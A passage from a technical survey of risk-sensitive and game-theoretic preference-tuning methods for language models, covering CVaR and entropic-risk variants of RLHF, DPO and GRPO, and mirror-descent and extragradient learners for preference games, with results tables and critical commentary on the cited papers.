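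| T | Entropy of responses | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.4 ± 1.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 27.8 ± 1.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 0.0 | 60.2 ± 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8 ± 2.3 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | 32.3 ± 0.2 | 60.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7 ± 1.2 | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 31.9 ± 0.2 | 59.9 ± 0.6 |

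These are averages over three training runs. The gains in mathematics are no larger than the spread between runs. The coding gain at T = 0.95 is clearer, but it becomes a loss at T = 0.8.

Both studies found that sharper policies help when the model has one attempt or a few. With many attempts at GSM8K, however, Omura and colleagues still found T below 1 better, while Slocum and colleagues found T above 1 better on the hard problems. Several differences could explain this. Omura and colleagues also adjusted the sampling temperature, tested on problems of all levels, and kept the β from an existing training recipe, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed it to 0.1. In coding, with more than 100 attempts, Omura and colleagues also found T above 1 better.

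Neither method is risk-averse. For any positive β_H, the optimal value is an exponential average that favours high rewards, and changing T alters only how widely the policy spreads its probability across responses. Spreading it more widely can make the policy riskier. In the A/B example at λ = 5, doubling β_H from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of the steady response A from 93% to 79%. The difference goes to B, which loses four times out of five against half of the opponents.

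## How is risk built into reward-based and direct preference methods?

Most preference tuning trains one policy against a fixed reward model or a fixed set of labelled pairs. The objective has no opponent, so a risk measure has to apply to something else that varies, such as the prompt, the sampled response, the next token, or the label on a pair. The methods differ in which of these they choose and in whether they give extra weight to bad outcomes or good ones.

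### Training on the worst episodes

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) changes the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF to optimise the CVaR of the reward. The CVaR is taken over the distribution of rewards for whole episodes, each consisting of a sampled prompt and the policy's response, so a low reward can come from a difficult prompt or from an unlucky response to an easy one.

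The usual estimate of the CVaR gradient takes a batch of B episodes with rewards R_i, finds the reward q̂ that marks off the worst fraction α, and computes

$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The update excludes episodes with rewards above q̂. Episodes with rewards below q̂ have negative weights, so the update makes their responses less probable. The further the reward is below q̂, the stronger this effect.

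Training on only the worst episodes from the start can fail, because they include hardly any successful responses to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model they have already fine-tuned on positive text, and they narrow the batch gradually. The first i₀ updates use every episode. After that, each update uses only the worst episodes, and their number falls linearly until it reaches αB at a fraction ρ of the way through training. With 100 episodes per batch, 1,000 updates, i₀ = 30, ρ = 0.95 and α = 0.2, update 490 uses the worst 60 episodes, and only the last 50 updates use the worst 20. They set ρ to 0.95 when they tested different schedules, so most of that training optimised a much milder CVaR than the value of α suggests.

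They also simplify the update by passing the selected episodes to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm, which compares each reward with a prediction from a second network called the critic. The critic learns from the same selected episodes, so its predictions describe the tail. Suppose two episodes in the tail have rewards of −3 and −2, and q̂ is −1.5. The CVaR gradient gives them weights of −1.5 and −0.5, which makes both responses less probable. If the critic predicts −2.5 for both, PPO gives them weights of −0.5 and +0.5, which makes the second response more probable even though it is still bad.

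This matters less if the tail consists of difficult prompts, since the least bad response to such a prompt may be the best one available to learn from. The method then amounts to ordinary RLHF on steadily harder prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues similarly describe their aim as focusing the policy on hazardous prompts.

The tests used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One task was to continue the opening of an IMDB film review as positively as possible. The other two were to continue internet text, from the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets, without toxicity. Automatic classifiers scored the continuations, and higher scores are better on all three tasks.

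| Average score on the hardest prompts | Untuned model | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The ranges for GPT-2 come from three training runs and overlap for film reviews. The gains on toxicity are several times larger than the variation between runs. GPT-J had a single run, which a 24-hour server limit stopped after 70% of the training data. To save memory, that run used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy.

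"Hardest" refers to the prompt's own score before the model adds anything. The cut-off was −2.5 for film reviews and +5 for the toxicity tasks. The toxicity cut-off is far above the untuned model's averages, so that group may include many ordinary prompts. The reported results are averages over hard prompts, so they would not reveal an occasional terrible response to an easy one.

Chaudhary and colleagues also report that the risk-averse model did better than RLHF across all prompts. This is surprising because a policy that maximises average reward under a given KL penalty will score at least as high on that average as a policy trained for the tail, unless it stopped short of its optimum or the other policy moved further from the reference. Both explanations are plausible here. In the film task, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76, but it also raised perplexity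 from 46.3 to 48.6. Perplexity measures how improbable a fixed set of positive reviews is under the model, so the model became worse at predicting normal text. Some of the gain may therefore come from a larger change to the model rather than from aversion to risk.

In one sample, the reward favoured a continuation that contradicts the prompt. The prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues the review by saying that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer would watch the film over and over again. The classifier scores this continuation 0.69, against −1.50 for the RLHF model's.

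### A risk measure at every token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, account for risk token by token within a response. Their method, Ra-DPO, treats the prompt and the tokens written so far as a state s, and the next token z as an action. The value Q(s, z) measures the prospects for the final reward after the model adds z, assuming the reference policy writes the rest.

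In ordinary token-level methods, Q is an expected reward. Ra-DPO instead uses a nested risk measure. It applies a risk measure Φ, either CVaR or entropic risk, at every token, working backwards from the end of the response so that each token's risk value is an input to the previous token's.

Nested CVaR can be much more pessimistic than CVaR over whole responses. Suppose a response has two tokens, each with two equally likely options, and one of the four possible responses has reward 0 while the others have reward 1. With α = 0.5, CVaR over whole responses averages the worst two and gives 0.5. Nested CVaR starts with the second token, where the worst half of the outcomes is 0 after one first token and 1 after the other. It then takes the worst half of these two values, which gives 0. Nested CVaR becomes more pessimistic as responses get longer. Nested entropic risk does not, because applying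 it at each token with the same λ gives the entropic value of the whole response.

Zhang and colleagues prefer nested risk measures because the best next action may depend on the whole history, not just the current state, when a risk measure is applied to the total reward. This reason is weaker for language models than for other reinforcement learning because a language model's state already contains all the text so far.

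The rest of the derivation follows DPO, one token at a time. With a KL penalty at each token, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,z)/\beta\big).$$

A token that leads to a certain reward of 0.6 now beats one that leads to 1.0 or 0.2 with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues then write the reward of a whole response as a constant for the prompt plus a sum of advantages, one for each token. The advantage is Q for the chosen token minus Φ of the Q values for all the tokens that the reference policy might have chosen. Solving the closed form for Q and substituting it makes the normalising constant disappear, because Φ is translation invariant. This leaves DPO's usual log-ratio plus a new term, the sequential risk ratio:

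$$D(x,y)=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}{\pi(z\mid s_t)}\right].$$

The loss then compares the two responses with this term included:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}+D(x,y_w)\Big]-\beta\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}+D(x,y_l)\Big]\right).$$

If Φ is the ordinary mean, D is a sum of KL divergences over tokens, and the method reduces to an earlier one, TDPO (token-level DPO). CVaR concentrates on the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. For example, if tuning changes the probabilities of four tokens from 25% each to 40%, 30%, 25% and 5%, the mean log-ratio is 0.24. The average over the worst quarter is 1.61, all of it from the token that fell to 5%.

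This example assumes that the worst quarter means the highest log-ratios. The derivation leaves this unclear because it replaces −Φ(log π/π_ref) with Φ(log π_ref/π), which is correct for a mean but switches to the opposite tail for a risk measure. If Φ averages the *lowest* values, as the main text's assumptions imply, it selects the tokens whose probabilities have risen most. The CVaR formula in Zhang and colleagues' appendix averages the highest values, which gives the sensible result. The same step also takes β outside Φ, which does not affect CVaR but changes the effective risk aversion by a factor of ten for entropic risk with β = 0.1.

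D(x, y_w) has a plus sign inside the loss, so in the first version of the method, Ra-DPO₁, the loss falls when the policy drifts from the reference along the preferred response. In the second version, Ra-DPO₂, Zhang and colleagues block the gradient through that term and multiply the whole correction by a coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9. The correction then only limits drift along the rejected response.

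The random quantity inside D is a ratio of token probabilities, so this term controls the risk of moving too far from the reference policy. A harmful response can involve very little drift if the reference policy would also have given it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work well for moderating harmful content, and say they aim to preserve the original model's abilities.

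The Ra-DPO paper reports two measures taken during training. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, and drift is the KL divergence summed over tokens. On IMDb film reviews with GPT-2 Large, Ra-DPO₁ with CVaR matched or exceeded TDPO's accuracy with less drift. On Anthropic HH, a set of about 170,000 dialogues with preference labels, the paper reports that Ra-DPO₂ almost always had both higher accuracy and less drift when used to train Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For a repeat of the 1.4-billion-parameter test with three random seeds, it describes accuracy as comparable to the baseline's and training as more stable. The reduction in drift is therefore better supported than the gain in accuracy. It is also expected, since the loss penalises a quantity closely related to the measured drift.

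For response quality, they used AlpacaEval, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, DPO won 44.7% of comparisons, the better version of TDPO 53.0%, Ra-DPO₁ 53.9% and Ra-DPO₂ 55.7%, each to within about half a point. The judge was a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The win rates above 50% are more likely to reflect its failure to recognise the better answers, or a bias towards text from models like itself, than a real advantage over GPT-4 Turbo for Pythia models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The ranking of the methods depends on the same judge.

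### Hard pairs and wrong labels

In Dr. DPO, the method by Wu and colleagues for datasets with wrong labels, the recorded pair is the random quantity. In terms of p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[p^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

Differentiating this shows what happens to hard pairs. Write m for the pair's margin, so that p = σ(m) and the derivative of log p with respect to m is 1 − p. A gradient step then raises the margin with a force proportional to

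$$p^{1/\beta'}\,(1-p).$$

The factor 1 − p is DPO's usual weight, and the new factor is smallest where that weight is largest. Their product peaks at p = 1/(1 + β′), so at the default β′ = 1 the pairs that get the most weight are those on which the model is undecided (p = 1/2). The product approaches 0 as p approaches 0.

A worst-case method has the opposite sign in the exponent. It minimises τ log E[exp(−(log p)/τ)], which is the entropic risk of the loss with risk aversion 1/τ. The force becomes p^(−1/τ)(1 − p). The table shows the force on one pair under each method, with β′ and τ both equal to 1. Only comparisons within a column matter.

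| Probability the model gives to the recorded choice | DPO | Dr. DPO | Worst-case DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |

Under the worst-case loss, a pair counts 900 times as much when the model assigns its label a probability of 1% rather than 90%. This gives rare dangerous cases the weight they need, but it also means that one mislabelled pair can outweigh hundreds of correctly labelled ones. Dr. DPO gives little weight to either rare dangerous cases or mislabelled pairs.

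A developer can reduce this conflict by grouping the pairs, for example by topic, and applying the worst-case weights to each group's average loss. Random mistakes raise every group's average loss by a similar amount, so a topic the model handles badly still has a higher loss than the others. The method fails if the mistakes cluster by topic.

To test tolerance of wrong labels, Wu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the Anthropic HH pairs, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the altered dataset.

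| Share of labels swapped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, Dr. DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 64.2% | – | – |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer. Dr. DPO leads in every row, including the one with no swaps, where Wu and colleagues attribute its lead to mistakes already in the data. On Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, its win rate was 63.7%, compared with 59.1% for DPO.

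Dr. DPO's win rate rises by five points when 40% of the labels are wrong, although its accuracy falls by seven, and this is hard to explain. Greater drift is not the reason, since Dr. DPO had a slightly lower KL divergence than DPO at that noise level (7.96 against 8.32). Either win rate and accuracy measure quite different things or the win rates vary a good deal from run to run, so the 13-point win-rate lead over DPO at 40% noise deserves some caution. The accuracy gains are more consistent, at three to four points at every noise level tested.

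Random label swaps also favour this method. They make wrong labels independent of content, so a surprising label is more likely than others to be wrong. The same weighting would probably do harm in a test where a rare category of prompt had correct but surprising labels.

### Guarding against later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after preference tuning, for instance to improve its mathematics, and it may lose some of what it learned before. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) addresses it with a method called FRPO, which aims for a policy whose reward stays high even after small changes to the policy. If ρ is the largest change allowed for, the objective is

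$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Q stands for the policy that might result from later fine-tuning. A KL penalty with strength β keeps the new policy near the old model, and a separate KL constraint with radius ρ applies to Q.

By the Gibbs identity, the inner minimum becomes the entropic value of the reward over the policy's own responses:

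$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}\big]\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A larger radius corresponds to a higher λ, and ρ = 0 gives back the average reward. (The paper writes λ for what is 1/λ here, so in its notation smaller values are more risk-averse.)

Rare failures matter here because later training can make them common. Suppose a policy gives an unacceptable answer to some prompt 5% of the time. A change with a KL divergence of 0.14 is enough to raise this to 20%. If the policy fails only 0.1% of the time, the same change raises the rate to about 5%, and reaching 20% takes a KL divergence of 0.88. The difference between 5% and 0.1% barely affects the average reward, but a much smaller change is enough to make failures common in the first policy.

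FRPO builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method without a critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward. The update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative ones less so. FRPO instead uses the group to estimate the exponential average. Differentiating the entropic value gives the advantage that replaces GRPO's:

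$$A(y)=\frac1\lambda\left(1-\frac{e^{-\lambda r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[e^{-\lambda r(y')}]}\right).$$

The table gives these advantages for groups of eight responses, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Group | Response | GRPO | Entropic, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven successes, one failure | The failure | −0.88 | −1.55 |
| | Each success | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| One success, seven failures | Each failure | −0.13 | −0.06 |
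| | The success | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Entropic risk nearly doubles the emphasis on a rare failure and halves the emphasis on a rare success. Training therefore shifts away from prompts that the model usually fails and towards prompts that it usually handles well, to remove their remaining failures. The risk-averse RLHF of Chaudhary and colleagues does nearly the reverse, because it compares episodes across the whole batch and the prompts with the worst rewards dominate training. Both methods are risk-averse, but FRPO penalises variation among the responses to one prompt, while the batch method mostly penalises differences between prompts.

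The objective protects only against changes to the model up to a certain size, and only for behaviour that the reward model scores on the training prompts. Extensive fine-tuning on a new task can change the model far more than that. The exponential average also comes from a small group of samples, and a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses will usually be missing from a group of eight.

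Horwitz and colleagues generalise the substitution, deriving risk-sensitive versions of DPO, GRPO and KTO by replacing the expectation in each method's preference term with a risk measure. The effect depends on what that expectation covers. For GRPO, entropic risk over the sampled responses gives a reward term like FRPO's. For DPO, entropic risk of the loss over the recorded pairs would give the worst-case weights discussed earlier, along with their sensitivity to wrong labels. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, using a loss based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. A risk-averse measure over those responses would likewise emphasise the examples that the model fits worst, whether they are hard or mislabelled.

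### Training on the best samples

Changing the sign of λ produces a method that seeks risk. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use this for mathematics, where a program can check each final answer. They maximise

$$\frac1b\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{b\,r(y)}\big],\qquad b>0,$$

which lies between the average reward and the highest reward. Their method, RS-GRPO, differs from GRPO only in the advantage. With b = 2, the entropic figures in the last table change places: a lone success among seven failures now has an advantage of 1.55, and a lone failure among seven successes has −0.42. The training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

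This is useful because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few approaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to strengthen the best of those and neglect better ones that the model rarely tries. Jiang and colleagues prove that a standard gradient step can even make the best action less probable. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%. A standard step with learning rate 1 raises the second answer to 57% and lowers the best one to 0.998%. With b = 8, the same step raises the best answer to 1.06%.

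They also prove that a large enough b always makes the best action more probable, but that increasing b beyond some point makes the gain smaller. A simulation with 100 possible actions showed both effects. The policy started near an action with reward 0.6, away from the best action, which had reward 1. It stayed near the starting action when b was below 4 and found the best action when b was 4 or more, but it learned more slowly when b was very large.

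The main tests used open models from the Qwen and Llama families, trained on three sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, most of them competitions with 30 or 40 problems each.

| Model and training set | Untuned, pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
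|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rises by 1.6 to 5 points, and pass@1 stays level or rises by up to 2.6. Pass@1 can improve even though the method no longer maximises it. For a reward of 0 or 1, the objective for a single problem increases with the chance of success whatever the value of b, so b only determines how training divides its effort among problems. More effort on hard problems can raise pass@1 if ordinary training would have got stuck on them.

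Methods that optimise pass@k directly sometimes scored higher on pass@k than the method of Jiang and colleagues. On the 7-billion-parameter model with DeepMath, one by Mahdavi and colleagues reached 51.0% on pass@32 but only 26.2% on pass@1. Jiang and colleagues say their method does better on pass@1 because several pass@k methods stop learning from a problem once the model solves it often enough, while theirs continues to give it some weight.

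With several hundred attempts, GRPO did worse than the untuned model in several cases, which suggests that it had mostly made existing solutions more likely. RS-GRPO outperformed the untuned model for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B. It did worse than the untuned model for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but still beat GRPO on both.

RS-GRPO also made the model less reliable on some problems. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods problem by problem on the 7-billion-parameter model. They found that 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved in up to 40% of attempts under RS-GRPO, while 3% went the other way. But 3% went from always solved to solved only most of the time, and 1% moved in the opposite direction. These changes help someone who can check 32 attempts and keep the correct one, but someone who has to rely on the first answer will see occasional failures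 on problems that the model always solved under GRPO.

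## How do mirror-descent and extragradient methods learn from pairwise preferences?

In a preference game, both players are copies of the model being trained, so the opponent changes whenever the policy does. Learning algorithms therefore approach the regularised equilibrium, θ\* = θ_ref + Pπ_θ\*/β, step by step. The standard algorithms are risk-neutral, meaning they maximise the average preference probability. They differ mainly in the opponent they use to calculate each step, and a poor choice can make training cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it.

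### Why self-play can cycle

A game with two numbers shows the problem. One player chooses x and wants f(x, y) = xy to be small. The other chooses y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players follow their own gradients at the same time with step size η, the update is

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta x.$$

Each move is at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it ends farther from the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the squared distance x² + y² by 1 + η², which is 1.25 when η = 0.5. A smaller step size slows this growth but never stops it.

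The path circles the equilibrium, so with small steps the average of all the points can still come close to it. Many guarantees for self-play therefore cover only the average of all the policies seen in training. A developer can sample from that average by picking one saved checkpoint at random for each prompt, but this requires keeping every checkpoint. With last-iterate convergence, the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so the developer needs to keep only that policy.

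Extragradient achieves it by looking one step ahead. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the starting point:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,(y + \eta x), \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta\,(x - \eta y).$$

With η = 0.5, the squared distance now shrinks by a factor of 0.75² + 0.5² = 0.8125 per step.

A regularising pull towards zero also stops the cycling. Adding (β/2)x² − (β/2)y² to the game changes the factor for plain steps to (1 − ηβ)² + η², which is below 1 whenever η is less than 2β/(1 + β²). The table uses β = 0.1, so η must be below about 0.2.

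| Method | Step size | Factor per step | Gradients needed to cut the squared distance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 0.5 | 1.15 | never |
| Plain steps | 0.1 | 0.990 | 463 |
| Extragradient | 0.5 | 0.696 | 26 |

Regularisation makes plain mirror descent converge, but only if the steps are small, and weaker regularisation requires smaller steps. Extragradient is much faster here, even though each of its steps needs two gradients.

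Preference games behave similarly when preferences form a cycle. In the Sunday game, mirror descent with η = 1 and no KL penalty circles the equal-thirds equilibrium about once every 65 steps. Near the equilibrium, its squared distance from that point, measured in logits, grows by about 0.9% per step. A run of three or ten iterations is too short to show this. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the squared distance falls by 18% per step at the same step size. With β = 0.01, mirror descent converges for step sizes up to about 2.1.

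If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate against every opponent, and plain mirror descent converges to it without cycling. The choice of learner should therefore matter most when real preferences contain strong cycles and the KL penalty is weak.

### One update, several opponents

Most of these learners share a single formula. Let μ_t be the opponent at step t. In logits, the update is

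$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t + \eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta\,P\mu_t .$$

Each step moves the policy a fraction ηβ of the way back to the reference and adds η times each response's win rate against an opponent policy μ_t. In ordinary mirror descent, the opponent is the current policy, so μ_t = π_t.

A language model has no separate logit for each response, so it cannot apply this formula directly. Zhou and colleagues show how to obtain the step from a generalised version of the IPO loss. With h(y) for the log-ratio log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), the loss is

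$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\rho}\Big[\Big(h(y)-h(y')-\tfrac1\beta\big[p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

The distribution ρ supplies the pair of responses whose probabilities change, and μ supplies the opponent. Both stay fixed during the gradient computation. If ρ draws pairs uniformly from all responses, one gradient step of the right size equals the exact mirror-descent update. One can replace each win rate with a single comparison against a response y″ from μ, which gives the right gradient on average. Each term then requires three responses and two judgements.

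Online IPO draws the pair from the current policy too, but compares the two responses with each other, so it needs one fewer response and one fewer judgement. The gradient is still zero at the regularised equilibrium, but responses that the policy rarely gives now have little influence on the update, so errors in their probabilities are slow to correct. IPO-MD, a variant from the same 2024 paper on online preference optimisation, instead draws its responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies.

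Nash-MD, the original learner of Munos and colleagues, keeps the common formula but uses such a mixture as the opponent:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}.$$

Sampling whole responses from this distribution is intractable, so Munos and colleagues approximate it by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities. The mixture also shifts the result. If the updates converge, the formula implies that the *mixture* is the regularised equilibrium for a slightly larger penalty, β/(1 − ηβ), and the trained policy is the best reply to that mixture. With β = 0.1 and a mixture weight ηβ of 0.125, this penalty is 0.114. The shift disappears as the step size η goes to zero.

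INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation) fits the mirror-descent step to a dataset of pairs. At each iteration the current policy generates pairs, a judge marks the winner, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-(1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)}-\eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

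As in IPO, the preferred response's log-probability margin over the rejected one has a fixed target, but here the margin is measured relative to a blend of the current and reference policies. Both policies are frozen, so developers can compute their log-probabilities once and store them.

#### Optimistic mirror descent

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, drop the penalty towards the original reference. Their method, ONPO, keeps an auxiliary policy θ′ and guesses that the next payoffs will resemble the last ones:

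$$\theta_t=\theta'_t+\eta\,P\pi_{t-1},\qquad \theta'_{t+1}=\theta'_t+\eta\,P\pi_t .$$

Optimistic mirror descent takes a trial step before each update, as extragradient does, but it reuses the previous payoffs for that step, so it needs only one new set of comparisons per iteration. In the xy game, steps of 0.5 eventually halve the squared distance to the equilibrium at each iteration. For a language model, ONPO fits two policies in succession to the same dataset, using a loss like INPO's.

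#### A reference that moves

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, (MPO) aim for the equilibrium of the original game, without the distortion that a KL penalty introduces. They use the penalty to reach a regularised equilibrium, make that equilibrium the new reference, and repeat. They prove that each regularised equilibrium is closer to the original one than the last, so the sequence converges to it. The update within a round is

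$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[A_k(y,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),$$

where A_k is the preference payoff minus a baseline, and π_ref stays fixed for a set number of iterations before the current policy replaces it. One frozen copy serves as both reference and opponent, so memory costs are modest.

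Using that copy as the opponent undermines the guarantee, however, because the proof needs each player to face the *current* policy within a round. Against a frozen opponent, a full round of training ends at the ordinary best reply, θ_ref + Pπ_ref/β, which is exactly one step of plain mirror descent with step size 1/β. A shorter round goes part of the way along the same line. The practical method is therefore unpenalised mirror descent with large steps, and in exact arithmetic it can cycle. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point by classifying MPO with the methods that have no lasting pull towards the original reference.

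#### Two calls to online IPO

EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, applies the common formula twice from the same starting point:

$$\theta_{t+1/2}=(1-\eta\beta)\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta\,P\pi_t,$$
$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\beta)\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta\,P\pi_{t+1/2}.$$

Each line is one gradient call on the generalised IPO loss. The first call uses the current policy as the opponent. The second takes only its opponent from the trial policy, and the pull towards the reference still comes from the current policy. An implementation has to save the starting weights and restore them before the second call. The saved copy is small when training changes only low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices.

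| Learner | Opponent | Frozen models needed | Responses and judgements per basic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent through online IPO | Current policy | Reference | 3 and 2 |
| Online IPO | Current policy | Reference | 2 and 1 |
| IPO-MD | Mixture | Reference, also used to generate | 2 and 1 |
| Nash-MD through online IPO | Mixture | Reference, also used to generate | 3 and 2 |
| INPO | Current policy | Reference and previous policy | 2 and 1 |
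| ONPO | Previous policy, then current | Auxiliary policy | 2 and 1, but two fits |
| MPO | Frozen copy | The same copy | 2 and 1 |
| EGPO | Current policy, then trial policy | Reference and saved weights | 6 and 4 |

Zhou and colleagues argue that gradient calls also follow the theory more closely than methods that fit each new policy to a target. The theory behind those methods assumes an exact fit, but in practice developers stop after a few gradient steps, and the errors can build up over the iterations. EGPO avoids this problem, but it requires uniform samples from all sensible responses, which nobody can draw. The experiments approximate them by sampling from the current policy at temperature 2, limited to the ten most likely tokens at each position.

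### What converges, and how quickly

The table collects the guarantees for exact calculations with a separate parameter for each response. T is the number of updates.

| Learner | Equilibrium | Policy that converges | Rate | Effect of noise in the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, no penalty | Original | Average of all policies | 1/√T | No guarantee |
| Mirror descent with penalty | Regularised | Final policy, if steps are small | (1 − ηβ)^T | No guarantee |
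| INPO | Regularised | Final policy, if it stays near the reference | 1/T | No guarantee |
| Nash-MD | Regularised, with a shift | Final policy | (1 − ηβ)^T plus an error of order η/β | No guarantee |
| ONPO | Original | Average of all policies | 1/T | No guarantee |
| MPO, with the current policy as opponent | Original | Final policy | Geometric in each round, no overall rate | No guarantee |
| EGPO | Regularised | Final policy | (1 − ηβ)^T | Adds a constant error |

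Online IPO and IPO-MD are missing because the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, from which most of these entries come, gives no rate for them.

Wang and colleagues use an earlier theorem that gives a stronger result for penalised mirror descent than that comparison, which lists only convergence of the average policy, at a rate of 1/T. The theorem covers *magnetic* mirror descent, which they note is ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game with a rescaled step. It shows that the final policy converges geometrically if the step is at most β/L², where L measures how quickly payoffs respond to changes in policy. For preference probabilities, L is at most 1, so any step up to β meets this condition.

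Extragradient's advantage is therefore that it can take larger steps, as in the xy game. The number of steps needed to cut the distance by a fixed factor is proportional to 1/(ηβ). With η limited to β, this number grows as 1/β², which is 100 at β = 0.1 and 10,000 at β = 0.01. EGPO's limit on η barely depends on β, so its number of steps grows only as 1/β.

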